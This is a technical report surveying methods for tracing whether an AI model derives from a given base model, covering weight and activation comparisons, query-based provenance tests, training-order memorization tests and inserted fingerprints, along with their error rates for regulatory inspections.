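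Because the test works one layer at a time, it can compare models of different shapes. To trace Llama 3.2-3B to Llama 3.1-8B, Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, 896 pairs, and counted a p-value below 0.0001 as a match. At that threshold, they should have expected about 0.09 false matches by chance. The test also indicated that when Meta reduced the number of hidden units per layer from 14,336 to 8,192, it kept units from all over the original layer, and it indicated which ones.

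For older designs without gate and up weights, the tester first trains a small gated layer to imitate the original layer in each model, then compares the imitations. This comparison gave a value of about 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its predecessor, which OpenAI trained separately.

### Comparing activations

Activations are the values a model computes inside its layers as it processes text. Comparing them also avoids the symmetry problem, and it works for some models of different sizes. The inspector still has to run both models and read their internal values, which is difficult to arrange when either model is secret.

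*REEF* (2024) uses a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same statements (say, 200) through both models and records the activations at a chosen layer. For each model, she makes a 200-by-200 table of how similar the activations are for each pair of statements. After centering the tables, she computes the cosine similarity between them. Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change its table, because the units are reordered the same way for every statement.

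REEF did worse than the weight comparisons on LeafBench. Its AUC was 0.896, and it detected only 63 percent of derived models at a false-match rate of 1 percent. The AUC was 0.843 for fine-tuned models and 0.851 for quantized ones. It also varied with the base model, from 1.000 for Mistral-7B to 0.750 for Llama 2-7B. Shao and colleagues suggest that running the same inputs through unrelated models makes their activations more alike than their weights are.

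Other tests of REEF varied in difficulty. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to rank possible parents, including close relatives of the true parent, for 22 suspect models. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, report that REEF identified the correct family in all 48 cases, but there were only six candidate families.

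An experiment by Tong and colleagues shows a more serious weakness. They trained a small model on web text and then continued training it on computer code. They did the same with a second model that started from different random weights. REEF gave the real descendant a similarity score of 0.557 to the original web-text model but gave the unrelated model a higher score, 0.580, so no threshold could have separated them correctly.

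Shared training data can also give unrelated models similar internal activations. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, converted activations near the end of each model into lists of its most likely next tokens and measured how much the lists overlapped. Pythia models of different sizes, trained on identical data but with no weights in common, had an average overlap of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 average between fine-tuned models and their real bases.

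Liu, Ning and colleagues (*FNF*, 2026) look for groups of units that become active together, which they call functional networks after similar patterns in brain scans. They run ten Wikipedia passages through each model and use a statistical method to pick out 64 groups in each. They track each group's average activity from token to token and calculate the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other. The score is the highest of the 4,096 correlations. It was 0.949 for Llama 2-7B and its chat version, and 0.958 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

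Like CKA, this method tolerates reordered units. It also linked Mistral-7B to Solar-10.7B, an enlarged model built from Mistral-7B, in a comparison where CKA failed. However, the highest of 4,096 correlations tends to be fairly large even for unrelated models, and Liu and colleagues set no fixed threshold for a match. They also report strong agreement between 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, which they count as a success because the models belong to one family. An inspector enforcing a rule about inherited weights could mistake that agreement for evidence that one model descends from the other.

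Xu and Sheng compare models using refusal vectors, which are derived from a narrower kind of activation. They run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through a model, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference points in the direction associated with refusing a request. They average this direction over the middle layers and compare the resulting vectors between models by cosine similarity.

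The experiments covered seven base models with between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters. Quantized versions scored at least 0.966 against their bases, fine-tuned versions between 0.68 and 0.93, and merged models between 0.67 and 0.79. Unrelated models scored below 0.1. In a separate test, the method identified the correct family, out of six, for all 76 derived models. Scores were lower for models whose safety training someone had deliberately undone (about 0.5) and for a pruned Llama model compared with other derivatives of the same base (about 0.3). Reordering the shared list, as Zhu and colleagues describe, should defeat this method too, because it compares activations position by position.

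Xu and Sheng also report scores of 0.53 to 0.63 between a distilled DeepSeek model and several relatives of Llama 3.1-8B. They describe distillation as transferring knowledge without preserving the original parameters, but Wu and colleagues list Llama 3.1-8B as the documented base of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter distilled model. The compared models therefore share inherited weights, and the scores are not evidence that refusal vectors can detect distillation when no weights are inherited.

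### Traces of the random start

SeedPrints looks for token preferences that a language model has before any training. Tong and colleagues gave 10,000 random inputs to a model with random weights, and about a fifth of the vocabulary accounted for the top prediction in 80 percent of cases. Which tokens the model favoured depended on the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. After training, the correlation with the original preferences was only about 0.006, but it was still above the level expected by chance.

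To test two models, the inspector feeds both the same random number sequences in place of text. She finds the output positions with the lowest average values in each model and keeps those that the two models share. For each of these positions, she measures whether the inputs that raise its value in one model also raise it in the other. She then compares these correlations with correlations from noise and reports a match if the p-value is below 0.01.

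Tong and colleagues trained small models from four seeds on the same text in the same order. Their test connected every trained model to its own starting weights and never to those of another seed. In the code experiment where REEF failed, the test gave a p-value near zero for the real descendant and between 0.48 and 0.83 for the unrelated model. On 58 LeafBench models, its AUC was 0.992, slightly lower than HuRef's.

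However, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that correlations between related models are weak and that their range overlaps with that of uncorrelated models. SeedPrints also has a conceptual problem, because it is designed to classify models as related even if they share only their random starting weights. Ritch's two Pythia runs shared only those weights, and neither run saved any training by using the other's model.

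Researchers have compared CodeLlama with Llama 2-7B by most of these methods, so the pair is a useful test of heavy retraining. For HuRef, the attention profile and REEF, the last column of the table gives the scores of two small unrelated models from experiments by Tong and colleagues.

| Test | CodeLlama and Llama 2-7B | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | 0.686 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
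| HuRef | 0.337 | 0.012 and 0.026 |
| Thakur and Khoury's score | 0.336 | 0.0004 or less |
| Profile of attention weights | 0.948 | 0.445 and 0.950 |
| REEF | 0.995 | 0.580 and 0.658 |
| Zhu and colleagues' matching version (p-value) | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | 0.16 to 0.60 |
| SeedPrints (p-value) | 0.002 | 0.10 to 0.90 |

Tong and colleagues count HuRef's score of 0.337 for CodeLlama as a missed match because they require at least 0.8. The threshold seems mostly at fault, because the score is more than ten times that of either unrelated model. The attention profile gives CodeLlama a much higher score, 0.948, but one of the unrelated models scored higher still. SeedPrints passes its own threshold of 0.01 but would not pass the 0.0001 that an inspector needs to check 100 candidates. Of these tests, the one by Zhu and colleagues gives the strongest evidence if nobody has reordered the units.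 If someone may have, their third test is the better choice.

### What a match leaves open

Neither Thakur and Khoury's score nor the tests by Zhu and colleagues can show which model was derived from the other. If a company and its foreign rival each accuse the other of copying, the result will support both accusations equally.

Researchers have had some success at working out which models are parents and which are children in larger collections of models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructs family trees from the distances between weights, but it assumes that the tester already knows whether each model was in a general or a specialised stage of training. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) looks for traces of fine-tuning on particular tasks. A child should differ from its true parent only on the task used to fine-tune it, and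 the measured change should be positive from parent to child and negative in reverse. The method then finds the family tree that best fits all the models. This could help with a set of public models that developers fine-tuned one task at a time. An inspector with one secret suspect model and one candidate parent would still have to rely on dates and training records to establish which came first.

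An inspector also cannot use the scores to check a limit on further training like the one in the Diffusion Rule. CodeLlama's score of 0.336 reflects training on 500 billion extra tokens, but pruning and merging also lower the score without comparable computation.

A weight comparison should also find no match when a model is distilled into one that started from its own random weights. In Thakur and Khoury's test with small GPT-2 models, distillation made the students agree with their teachers more often, but the average weight-comparison score was 0.002, about the same as for unrelated models. This result is correct if the rule covers only inherited weights, but it misses a derived model if the rule uses a broader definition, such as the one in Google's Gemma terms.

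## Can a model's answers show which base model it came from?

An inspector who can only query a derived model can often link it to its base, because fine-tuning leaves many of the base model's word choices unchanged. In favourable conditions, the best published tests detect between 80 and 98 percent of derived models. However, researchers have mostly run these tests on small models, without the system prompts, filters and search components of a real service.

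### Why derived models keep their base model's choices

Models complete predictable prompts such as "To be or not to" in the same way, so their answers cannot be used to tell them apart. Nikolić and colleagues instead use unfinished sentences such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", where the next word could be "manuscript", "scroll", "pottery" or many others. Small differences in probability determine which word a model ranks first, so models trained separately by two developers will often rank the words differently.

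A developer who fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions has no reason to change how it ranks "manuscript" and "scroll". The training examples rarely involve that choice, so the derived model usually ranks the two words as its base model did. One such agreement is weak evidence, but hundreds can distinguish the base model from other candidates. When Nikolić and colleagues ranked the possible parents of each derived model by agreement, the true parent came first in 93 percent of cases in one benchmark and 89 percent in the other.

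### Model Provenance Testing

Their method has five steps:

1. Collect T prompts. Nikolić and colleagues had five commercial language models write unfinished sentences of five to twenty words.
2. Send every prompt to the suspect model, the candidate base model and a set of control models that are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. Record the first token of each reply. If the interface samples its replies at random, repeat the prompt and take the most frequent token.
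3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the candidate agree, and the corresponding share μᵢ for each control.
4. For each control, test whether μ is higher than μᵢ by more than chance would explain.
5. Report a match only if the candidate beats every control.

Suppose the inspector sends 1,000 prompts. Heron, the suspect, agrees with Alder on 460 of them and with three controls on 380, 350 and 300. The usual test for comparing two proportions is

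z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

where m is the average of μ and μᵢ. For the closest control, z is about 3.6 and the p-value is about 0.00015. The other two p-values are smaller still.

The method runs several tests, so it tightens the thresholds with the Holm–Bonferroni procedure. With three controls and an overall limit of 5 percent, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.017, the next at most 0.025 and the largest at most 0.05. All three p-values meet these thresholds, so the inspector reports a match.

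The 5 percent limit accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for resemblance caused by similar training text. If the closest control had agreed with Heron on 440 prompts, the p-value would have been 0.18, too high to count as a match. With 10,000 prompts and the same rates of agreement, the p-value would fall to about 0.002, and that two-point difference would count as a match.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. The first benchmark has ten base models and ten fine-tuned versions of each. The second has 57 smaller base models and 531 suspects, of which 383 derive from one of those bases and 148 have no known parent. No base was singled out in advance, so the tester had to pick the model most similar to the suspect and then show that it was more similar than every other model.

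Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the test correctly traces.

| Prompts per model | First benchmark: precision | First benchmark: recall | Second benchmark: precision | Second benchmark: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89 percent on the first benchmark and 82 percent on the second. Nikolić and colleagues summarise the results as 90 to 95 percent precision and 80 to 90 percent recall. Precision fell as they added prompts because, as the Heron example suggests, a larger sample also picks up weak similarities between unrelated models.

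The choice of controls matters at least as much as the number of prompts. The main experiments used every base model in a benchmark as a control. When Nikolić and colleagues instead drew only four controls at random, precision dropped to 55 percent on the first benchmark and below 10 percent on the second, which includes medical and coding models. If all the controls are models that write general prose, any two coding models will look related. An inspector should therefore choose controls that resemble the candidate base as closely as possible, including other models by the same company.

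A verifier can use fewer prompts by choosing ones on which known models disagree. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 prompts for each one they kept, favouring those that produced disagreement. Two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64 percent of random prompts but only 16 percent of selected ones. For pairs of base models, average agreement fell from 33 to 6 percent. With this method, 500 selected prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

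A further experiment tested only whether a candidate parent named in advance was the right one. Precision rose to nearly 100 percent, but the wrong candidates were mostly chosen at random from the list of base models. An inspector is more likely to suspect a system because it already resembles the controlled model, and those cases are harder.

### Prompts made for one base model

Many random prompts reveal nothing about a particular base model, so an inspector can instead search for prompts that produce an unusual response from that model and hardly any others. The search requires the base model's weights, but only interface access to the suspect model. Unlike an inserted fingerprint, such a prompt requires no change to the base model, so the search can begin after the model's release.

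Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, made an early version for chatbots. They took 50 simple questions, such as where the sun rises, and chose a wrong answer for each. For each question, a program searched for a string of 32 word fragments that made the base model give that wrong answer when placed before the question. Each search took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

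When given the strings made for Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, most versions of those models fine-tuned by outside developers gave 20 to 58 percent of the planned wrong answers, while unrelated models gave at most 4 percent. But three versions that Meta and Mistral had retrained themselves gave only 12 to 14 percent. Jin and colleagues put this down to much heavier training than outsiders can usually afford.

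Related models caused a more serious problem. Mistral-7B-v0.2, which Jin and colleagues list as a separate model rather than a fine-tuned version of v0.1, gave 70 percent of the wrong answers planned for v0.1. No genuine derivative of v0.1 scored above 32 percent, so no threshold could have accepted the derivatives and rejected this model. Jin and colleagues attribute the high score to similar designs and training. Alternatively, Mistral may have reused some of v0.1's weights, which a weight comparison could check.

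*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice between two words instead of planned wrong answers. Its method, LLMPrint, starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and a pair of ordinary words from one category, such as "tiger" and "wolf". It searches for a 20-token ending that makes the base model slightly more likely to output "tiger" than "wolf".

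Before a model converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, each token has a raw score. If s⁺ is the score for "tiger" and s⁻ the score for "wolf", the search minimises

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻) + α|s⁺ − s⁻| + β·max(0, log Σ exp(sₖ) − s⁺)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every other token k. The first term rewards a preference for "tiger". The second keeps that preference small, because a strong one could easily show up in unrelated models as well. The third applies when all the other tokens together outweigh "tiger", since small changes to the model could then drown out the comparison. The constants α and β set the balance between these aims.

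Hu and colleagues made 300 such prompts for each base model. The tester records which word of each pair the suspect model chooses and counts how often its choice matches the base model's. She sets the threshold at 1.64 standard deviations above the average agreement of 13 unrelated models with the base model on the same prompts.

The experiments covered five base models (135 million to 8 billion parameters), 463 post-trained suspects and 230 quantized ones. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among the five base models.

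| Access to the suspect | Post-trained models detected | False matches | Quantized models detected | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 90.3–96.7% | 0–0.6% | 87.5–95.7% | 0–0.5% |
| Replies only | 86.7–96.1% | 0–1.5% | 81.2–98.4% | 0–1.2% |

The test also detected 64 of 70 merged models that included Llama 3-8B. The derived models it missed had often lost much of their general ability. For example, the versions of Mistral-7B it missed scored about 20 percentage points below the original on their worst of three standard tests.

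The low rates of false matches offer limited reassurance because every suspect descended from one of the same five bases. The unrelated suspects for each base therefore came from only four others. Llama 3-8B had no false matches among 579 unrelated suspects, but 167 of these were versions of Mistral-7B, so testing them mostly repeated one comparison. The experiments also did not include a pair like Mistral-7B v0.1 and v0.2, which would have been a harder test.

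The number of queries needed depends on what the interface returns. If it returns token probabilities, one query per prompt is enough, and the 20 most likely tokens work almost as well as the full list. If it returns only text, Hu and colleagues send each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries, which a service might well notice or limit. More sampling did not always help, since false matches for Llama 3-8B rose to 9.3 percent with 200 repetitions per prompt.

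Results are much weaker on LeafBench, the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, whose suspect models include fine-tuned models, quantized models and models with altered sampling settings. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) swaps neighbouring letters in a few words of a prompt and compares how the replies of two models change. At a false-match rate of 1 percent, it detected 40 percent of derived models, the best result among the reply-only methods the paper compared. By contrast, *SELF* (2025), which reads the weights, detected 97.9 percent at the same false-match rate on 65 LeafBench models.

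The LeafBench comparison included neither LLMPrint nor the method of Nikolić and colleagues. LLMPrint's better results may be due to tailoring its prompts to one base model, or to testing on easier suspects. Until someone tests LLMPrint on LeafBench, an inspector should not assume she will detect nine out of ten derived models from their replies.

### What a real service does to the test

The tests above mostly assume that the model receives the inspector's prompt nearly unchanged and that the inspector sees the first token the model generates. Commercial services often meet neither condition. A chatbot may respond to an unfinished sentence by asking what the user wants. Many services also let the model reason privately before it replies, so the first visible token depends on both the prompt and that reasoning.

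A long system prompt can influence a reply more than the inspector's short question does. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) measured this effect with 18 service set-ups, including a medical assistant and a museum guide. Some set-ups included instructions to reason step by step or a template for retrieved documents. Three older methods correctly identified which of 27 models was behind the service in 7.5, 36.6 and 48.1 percent of cases when their reference replies were generated with a general system prompt.

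Filters can block the questions these tests rely on. LLMmap, one of the older methods, partly uses questions that provoke a model's safety training. A filter for attempts to bypass safeguards rejected four of its eight questions, and a filter for off-topic questions rejected 133 of its 144 attempts across the 18 set-ups. LLMPrint's odd strings of tokens did better against filters designed to catch hidden instructions, with 95 percent passing one filter and 81 percent passing another. But Hu and colleagues did not test them against a filter for off-topic questions, and a service that only books flights could reasonably refuse to output a random word.

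Li and colleagues get around both problems by asking questions that suit the service. They take the first part of the service's answer, ask each candidate model to continue it, and compare each continuation with the rest of the original answer. The long opening gives every candidate much of the context that the hidden system prompt created. They also ask a follow-up question. The combined method identified the right model in 80.6 percent of cases, and the off-topic filter rejected only 3 of 54 questions. The experiment tested only models as their developers offer them, so it does not show whether the method would trace a fine-tuned version to its base.

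Retrieval and tools can make answers weaker evidence of a model's origin, because part of the reply then comes from outside the model. Suppose a base model consistently gives the wrong boiling point for an obscure chemical. A derived model may have inherited the error, but if it looks the figure up, the inspector sees the correct number and misses the evidence. Two services with unrelated models may also give matching answers because they search the same database.

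*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to check whether a service runs the model it advertises, using five models under six combinations of system prompt, sampling temperature and retrieval. Older methods often reported a substitution where there was none, and one did so in 29 of 30 trials. These changes in settings would also tend to make a test of descent miss real matches, because they make a derived model's replies less like its base's.

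Some services also route requests among several models. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, Heron agreed with Alder half the time, unrelated models agreed with Alder a quarter of the time, and a match required about 66 agreements. If the service sends only 30 percent of requests to Heron and the rest to an unrelated model, the expected agreement is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 25 = 32.5 percent, or 65 prompts. The inspector would then detect Heron slightly less than half the time, instead of almost always. If the service sends hard questions to one model and easy ones to another, simple prompts might never reach the model she wants to test.

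An inspector with legal authority could avoid much of this by requiring the operator to provide an interface without the system prompt, filters, tools or routing, preferably one that returns token probabilities. She would then need to confirm that this interface runs the same model as the public service.

### Tests at frontier size

Researchers have not shown that these tests of descent work on the largest models. Nikolić and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters because their graphics processors had limited memory, and Jin and colleagues used base models of about 7 billion. Hu and colleagues tested the largest models of the three, Phi-4-14B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Their method, LLMPrint, detected between 89 and 100 percent of the derivatives of these two models and produced no false matches. China's draft export controls would apply to models with 2 trillion parameters,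 a hundred times as many as GPT-OSS-20B.

Existing tests on frontier services check whether two models are the same, not whether one derives from the other. Fang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and later GPT-6 Astra, to see whether a reseller was supplying the advertised model.

Size alone may not make a model's base harder to identify, since LLMPrint did about as well at 20 billion parameters as at 8 billion. Heavy retraining is a bigger worry. ProFLingo had the most trouble recognising the versions that Meta and Mistral retrained themselves, and a company able to run a frontier model can probably afford retraining on that scale. Cursor's Composer 2 would make a useful test case because its base, Kimi K2.5, has public weights and Cursor has acknowledged the connection.

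### Screening a thousand systems

Suppose an inspector screens 1,000 AI systems for descendants of one controlled model, and 20 of them are derived from it. Her test detects 85 percent of derived models and has a false-match rate of 1 percent, both roughly in line with LLMPrint's published results. She would correctly identify 17 of the 20 derived systems and wrongly match about 10 of the other 980. Only 17 of her roughly 27 matches, or 63 percent, would be right.

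In general, if π is the share of systems that are derived, r the detection rate and f the false-match rate, the share of matches that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

| Derived systems among 1,000 | Detection rate | False-match rate | True matches | False matches | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 85% | 1% | 425 | 5 | 99% |
| 20 | 85% | 1% | 17 | about 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 85% | 0.1% | 17 | about 1 | 95% |
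| 20 | 40% | 1% | 8 | about 10 | 45% |

The first two rows describe the same test. Its precision falls from 99 to 63 percent only because derived models are rarer in the second population. The last row uses the detection rate Han and colleagues obtained on LeafBench, and most matches in that row are wrong.

For this reason, the precision that Nikolić and colleagues report does not apply to an inspection. All 100 suspects in their first benchmark were derived models, so the only possible false match was to the wrong parent. The results therefore cannot show how often the test would wrongly identify an unrelated system as derived. In the second benchmark, 72 percent of the suspects were derived, compared with 2 percent in the example.

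The second benchmark does allow a rough upper limit on the false-match rate. With 2,000 prompts, the test's 77 percent recall means about 295 correct matches, and its 92 percent precision means about 26 wrong ones. If all 26 involved the 148 models with no known parent, the test linked about 17 percent of those models to some base. That rate would produce around 170 false matches among 980 unrelated systems. But if the errors were spread evenly over the 57 bases the tester could choose from, a search for descendants of one particular base would have a false-match rate of about 0.3 percent. The errors would probably cluster on bases with close relatives, so the rate could be much higher for some controlled models than for others.

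To be 95 percent confident that a false-match rate is no higher than 0.1 percent, a researcher would need about 3,000 independent trials on unrelated models without a single error. LLMPrint's 579 error-free trials for Llama 3-8B would support a limit of about 0.5 percent if they were independent, but they came from only four other base models.

A match from replies alone is therefore a weak basis for accusing a company, but it is more useful for deciding where to look next. In the example, the inspector could ask for access to the weights of 27 systems instead of 1,000, and comparing weights should clear most of the 10 that were wrongly flagged. She would still miss three derived systems, or more if developers had altered theirs to avoid detection.

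## Can memorized sequences identify the base model?

Memorized text can identify a base model even among models trained on the same data, but the inspector needs records or secrets that only the base model's developer has. A model has memorized a passage if training on that passage made the model assign it an unusually high probability. Fine-tuning usually preserves much of this memorization, so a derived model tends to assign high probability to the same passages as its base.

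Most memorization is unintended, and an inspector can look for its traces in the suspect model's token probabilities. A developer can also train a model to memorize secret prompts and responses before release. Most researchers call these inserted fingerprints, but Liu and colleagues call them watermarks in their survey and reserve "fingerprint" for properties that a model has without such training.

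### What a model memorizes

A model that has never seen a particular 20-token sentence from a news site might give each token a probability of 0.2, so the probability of the whole sentence is 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. A model that has memorized the sentence might give each token a probability of 0.9, which raises the probability of the whole sentence to about 1 in 8.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis of memorization, explains that a model may memorize some passages and not others, and that text repeated in the training data is more likely to be memorized. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, reports that word-for-word memorization takes a fair amount of repetition. Apparent exceptions are often standard templates or common phrases.

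Famous or often-copied text is poor evidence of origin, because models that different developers trained on the web can all reproduce well-known speeches. The shuffled order of the training text is better evidence, because it differs from one training run to the next.

Models memorize text seen recently in training more strongly than earlier text. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a small GPT-2 model and saved a copy after every 1,000 steps. Each copy had memorized the text from the latest 1,000 steps most strongly, and later copies had memorized that same text less. They found the same pattern in Pythia models, more clearly in larger ones.

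### Testing for the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues compare a trained model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing remains faintly visible under later writing. Their test looks for a faint record of the base model's training order in the suspect model:

1. Alder's developer draws a random sample of passages from its training data and notes when Alder read each one.
2. The inspector sends the passages to Heron, the suspect, and records the logarithm of the probability that Heron gives each passage.
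3. She subtracts the same figure for an unrelated reference model. This removes much of the variation that arises because some passages are easier to predict than others.
4. She calculates the rank correlation between these differences and the times at which Alder read the passages.
5. She converts the correlation into a p-value. If Heron derives from Alder, it should favour the passages that Alder read later.

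Suppose there are only five passages, and Heron's scores rise in exactly the order in which the passages appeared in Alder's training run. Five passages can be ordered in 120 ways. If Heron has no connection with that training run, the shuffle was equally likely to produce any of them, so the chance of perfect agreement is 1 in 120, or 0.008. If Heron's ranking swaps two neighbouring passages, the correlation is 0.9. Five of the 120 orders agree at least that well, so the p-value is 0.042.

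As with reordered hidden units, the guarantee holds whatever text Heron's developer used, but it requires that Alder's developer shuffled the training data, which is common practice. If the developer trained Alder in stages, the test still works within any stage whose data was shuffled.

Real correlations are only about 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The strength of the evidence depends on the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of passages. With a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 passages give a p-value of about 0.0008, and a million give about 10⁻²³.

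### Results with and without queries

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and 12 of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Both families have public training data in a known order. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of the Pythia derivatives and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo derivatives. Three small Pythia derivatives had p-values between 0.03 and 0.64, so an inspector would probably have missed them. Their developers' changes had also made these three much worse at predicting ordinary text.

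The training-order test also avoided a false match that a comparison of answers produced. EleutherAI trained two versions of Pythia-1.4B separately, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the two versions using the method of Nikolić and colleagues, with passages from the collection as prompts, and the method linked them with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The training-order test gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.96, depending on which model's training order they used.

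The test also showed that the documentation for one published Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters is almost certainly wrong. According to the documentation, the model was trained on the deduplicated data, but the p-value was 0.91 for that training order and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order that included duplicates.

How much text an inspector needs depends heavily on whether they can query the suspect model. In the table, the results without queries are medians over repeated trials.

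| Access | Suspect model | Text used | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, with token probabilities | OLMo-7B after 544 billion further tokens of training | 64 million tokens | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Queries, with token probabilities | OLMo-1.7-7B after 2.3 trillion further tokens | 256 million tokens | below 10⁻⁴ |
| Queries, replies only | OLMo-7B, unmodified | 3 million prompts | 0.00016 |
| No queries, matching phrases | Pythia-6.9B, unmodified | 6.4 million tokens | 0.002 |
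| No queries, matching phrases | Pythia-6.9B after 30 percent more training | 19.2 million tokens | 0.044 |
| No queries, retrained copies | OLMo-2-7B, unmodified | 640 tokens | 0.0014 |

The first two rows suggest that the signal can survive very heavy retraining. In both cases, the further training was another pass over the same kind of data in a new order, and the test still detected the order of the first pass.

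An inspector who cannot query the suspect model has to work from text the model has already produced, such as posts on a social media account. One method counts the phrases of up to eight tokens that this text shares with each batch of Alder's training data, and checks whether the text matches later batches more often. Kuditipudi and colleagues say the method needs several hundred thousand tokens, but in their trials the median p-value was 0.3 at 640,000 tokens. It fell to 0.002 at 6.4 million tokens, roughly the length of 50 novels.

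The other method needs far less text but far more computation. The developer takes a saved copy of Alder from near the end of training and repeats the last part of the run several times, with the data in a different order each time. If Heron derives from the real Alder, its text should be more probable under the real Alder than under the copies. In tests with tiny models, the method stopped working after the suspect was fine-tuned on as little as 1 percent of the original amount of data. For a frontier model trained with 10²⁶ operations, repeating the last 1 percent would take 10²⁴ operations per copy, which is MIRI's proposed limit for an entire training run.

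Querying is inexpensive but hard to do discreetly. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. Their estimate assumes seven requests for each of 8 million passages, or 56 million requests, which the service's operator would surely notice. The service also might not return the probabilities. The researchers ran the models in their experiments themselves, so an inspector would probably need the same kind of plain interface as for comparing answers.

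If the order of Alder's training data shows up in Heron, then something passed from Alder to Heron, and not the other way round. A distance between weights does not show this direction. However, what passed to Heron may not have been Alder's weights. The tests without queries show that text generated by Alder carries traces of Alder's training order, so a model trained on enough of that text might pick them up too.

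### Secret prompts and responses

A developer inserts a fingerprint by fine-tuning the model to answer a secret prompt, called a key, with a chosen response. An inspector later sends the key to a suspect model and checks for that response. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) inserted 24,576 key-response pairs into Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of quality on standard tests. Older methods could insert only a few hundred before the model became noticeably worse.

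It is hard to choose responses that are unusual enough to be evidence but natural enough not to damage the model. Nasery and colleagues use ordinary English keys of 16 tokens and responses of one token. For each key, they rank the tokens that the model might produce next, exclude the most likely ones, which together account for 80 percent of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. For a key that ends "she opened the door and saw a", the most likely next words might be "man" or "woman", and the secret response might be "lantern". Before the fine-tuning, the model gave the chosen responses an average probability of 1.4 percent.

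The method mixes ordinary text written by the original model into the fine-tuning that adds the fingerprints, and after every step it pulls the weights back towards their original values. To test persistence, the fingerprinted model was fine-tuned again on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. More of the fingerprints survived than with two older designs.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use only ten secret questions and count two correct responses as a match. They assume that an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving any one response, which is higher than the rates they measured. The chance that it gives at least two of the ten is then

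1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. This figure is sensitive to the assumption:

| Chance that an unrelated model gives one secret response | At least 2 of 10 | At least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0045% | practically zero |
| 1.4% | 0.8% | practically zero |
| 33% | 90% | 0.3% |

The last row is the worst case for the design by Nasery and colleagues. They pick each response at random from three tokens, so an unrelated model can get no more than one in three right on average, whatever text it learned from. Like the guarantee from the shuffled training order, this one does not depend on a choice of control models. With more keys, it becomes useful even in the worst case. By the formula in their paper, an unrelated model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving at least 60 of 100 secret responses.

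Hidden system prompts can also interfere with these tests. Russinovich and colleagues found that instructions such as talking like a pirate cut the success rate of Nasery's fingerprints from 100 percent to below 10 percent. A different training option restored it to about 90 percent but made the model less reliable at following system prompts. Russinovich and colleagues instead include many system prompts in the fingerprint training. With this method, natural-sounding questions worked 83 percent of the time. Questions made of random tokens worked more than 99 percent of the time, but an operator can filter them out more easily.

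These fingerprints also survived ordinary fine-tuning. After training on medical conversations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually needed one or two rounds of questions to produce two correct responses, and never more than 25. The worst case, a differently fine-tuned model with an awkward system prompt, needed 270 rounds.

Newer designs rely less on exact replies. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes the owner's identity across the meaning of many answers and lowers average benchmark accuracy by at most 0.02. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its conclusions in a private pattern when it answers questions on a chosen subject. The pattern survived fine-tuning, pruning and distillation into another model. That would help a company protect its product, but an inspector enforcing a rule about copied weights would have to rule out distillation before treating the pattern as proof.

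### Who would hold the records and keys?

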